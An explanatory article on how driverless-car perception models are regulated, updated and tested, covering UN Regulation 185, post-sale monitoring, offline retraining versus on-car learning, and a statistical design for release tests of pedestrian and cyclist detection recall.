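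In June, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation 185, will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the United Nations notice of 30 July (2026). The draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

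A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the new rules depend less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale. This approach suits automated driving, which no short list of tests can cover, but it makes monitoring essential. In April, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The article presents a project to build such a system, which gives the project's members a reason to stress the gap. Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) similarly argues that the European rules leave the uncertainty unresolved at approval and continue the experiment on public roads.

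In the United States, manufacturers generally certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. In early 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global rules to inform the government's position (NHTSA, 2026). It also plans to extend crash reporting for automated and driver-assistance systems, with modifications (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Incident Reporting*, 2026). Crash reports can reveal a bad update, but only after people have been exposed to it.

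### Learning in the car or retraining outside it

A model that learns in the car could adapt within minutes to a road with broken streetlights, and the images would never have to leave the vehicle. But the best methods on CLAD-C need correct labels, which a car on the road does not have, and adapting without labels often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. If 10,000 cars learned separately, they would soon be running 10,000 different models, and testing one would not establish that the others were safe.

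With offline retraining, cars collect images, people label them, and engineers train and test a new version before every car receives the same frozen weights. A 2023 position paper from car and parts manufacturers is consistent with this approach. The ITU expert praised the paper for highlighting good practice in testing, freezing and deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). The disadvantage is that every car keeps making the old version's mistakes until the new one is ready.

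Continual learning can still reduce the training needed for offline retraining. In *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) let a model keep all its old data and measured how much training it needed to match one trained from scratch. In their main example, a ResNet-18 trained on 70 classes of CIFAR-100 had to learn the other 30. Simply continuing to train it on all 100 classes was slower than starting again and gave lower accuracy, because a trained network can lose some of its ability to learn.

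Four changes together matched the accuracy of training from scratch with 2.7 times less computation. The first multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added a little random noise, which made the network easier to retrain. The second added a penalty that pulled the weights towards random starting values. The third used the easiest and hardest tenths of the old examples only a tenth as often as the rest, and the fourth lowered the learning rate faster than usual.

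The study used ordinary image collections, not driving data, and its treatment of hard examples could be dangerous in a car. The method sets aside the hardest examples, on the theory that the network never learns them anyway. It measures difficulty by how often the model classified an example correctly during earlier training. A tenth of the CLAD-C stream is about 2,225 objects, which is enough to include all 221 tricycles and all 762 pedestrians and cyclists seen at night. Engineers who used this method would have to exempt safety-relevant classes, or at least check what it had set aside.

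### A release test that would support the claim

A carmaker that wanted to claim better recognition of vulnerable road users could test each frozen version of its detector before release. The test would use whole images from drives not used in training and measure the detector's recall, counting missed people as errors. It would score pedestrians, cyclists and tricycles separately by day and by night, and all six results would have to pass. It would count only people far enough away for the car to stop, since detecting them later may not prevent a collision. The carmaker would also limit false alarms, because a detector could otherwise pass by reporting cyclists everywhere.

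The minimum recall should come from the safety case, because it depends on how many errors the other sensors and the planner can compensate for. If the minimum is 90%, the lower end of the confidence interval for recall has to be above 90%, so a measured recall of 91% with an interval reaching down to 87% would not be enough. With a one-sided 95% limit, a detector whose true recall is 95% would have about an 80% chance of passing on 180 different cyclists. But it has to pass six such tests, and its chance of passing all six would be only 26% if the results were independent. With about 330 people in each group, that chance rises to 83%.

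The new version should also be no worse than the previous one. Suppose both are tested on 1,000 cyclists at night, and the new version finds 30 the old one missed but misses 40 the old one found. Its recall is one point lower, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points lower to 0.6 points higher. An interval that includes zero does not show that the update is harmless. The carmaker would have to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, perhaps one point, and release the new version only if every value in the interval was better than that limit. To stop small losses from accumulating over successive updates, it should also make the same comparison with the first approved version.

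This comparison needs far more data than the minimum does. If the two versions disagree on 7% of cyclists, it takes about 2,700 different cyclists to narrow the interval to one point either way. Even then, a new version exactly as good as the old one would pass only about half the time. Six groups of this size would be about 16,000 people. SODA10M has 20,000 labelled images, so a carmaker could feasibly label on this scale. Finding 2,700 different tricycles at night would be much harder.
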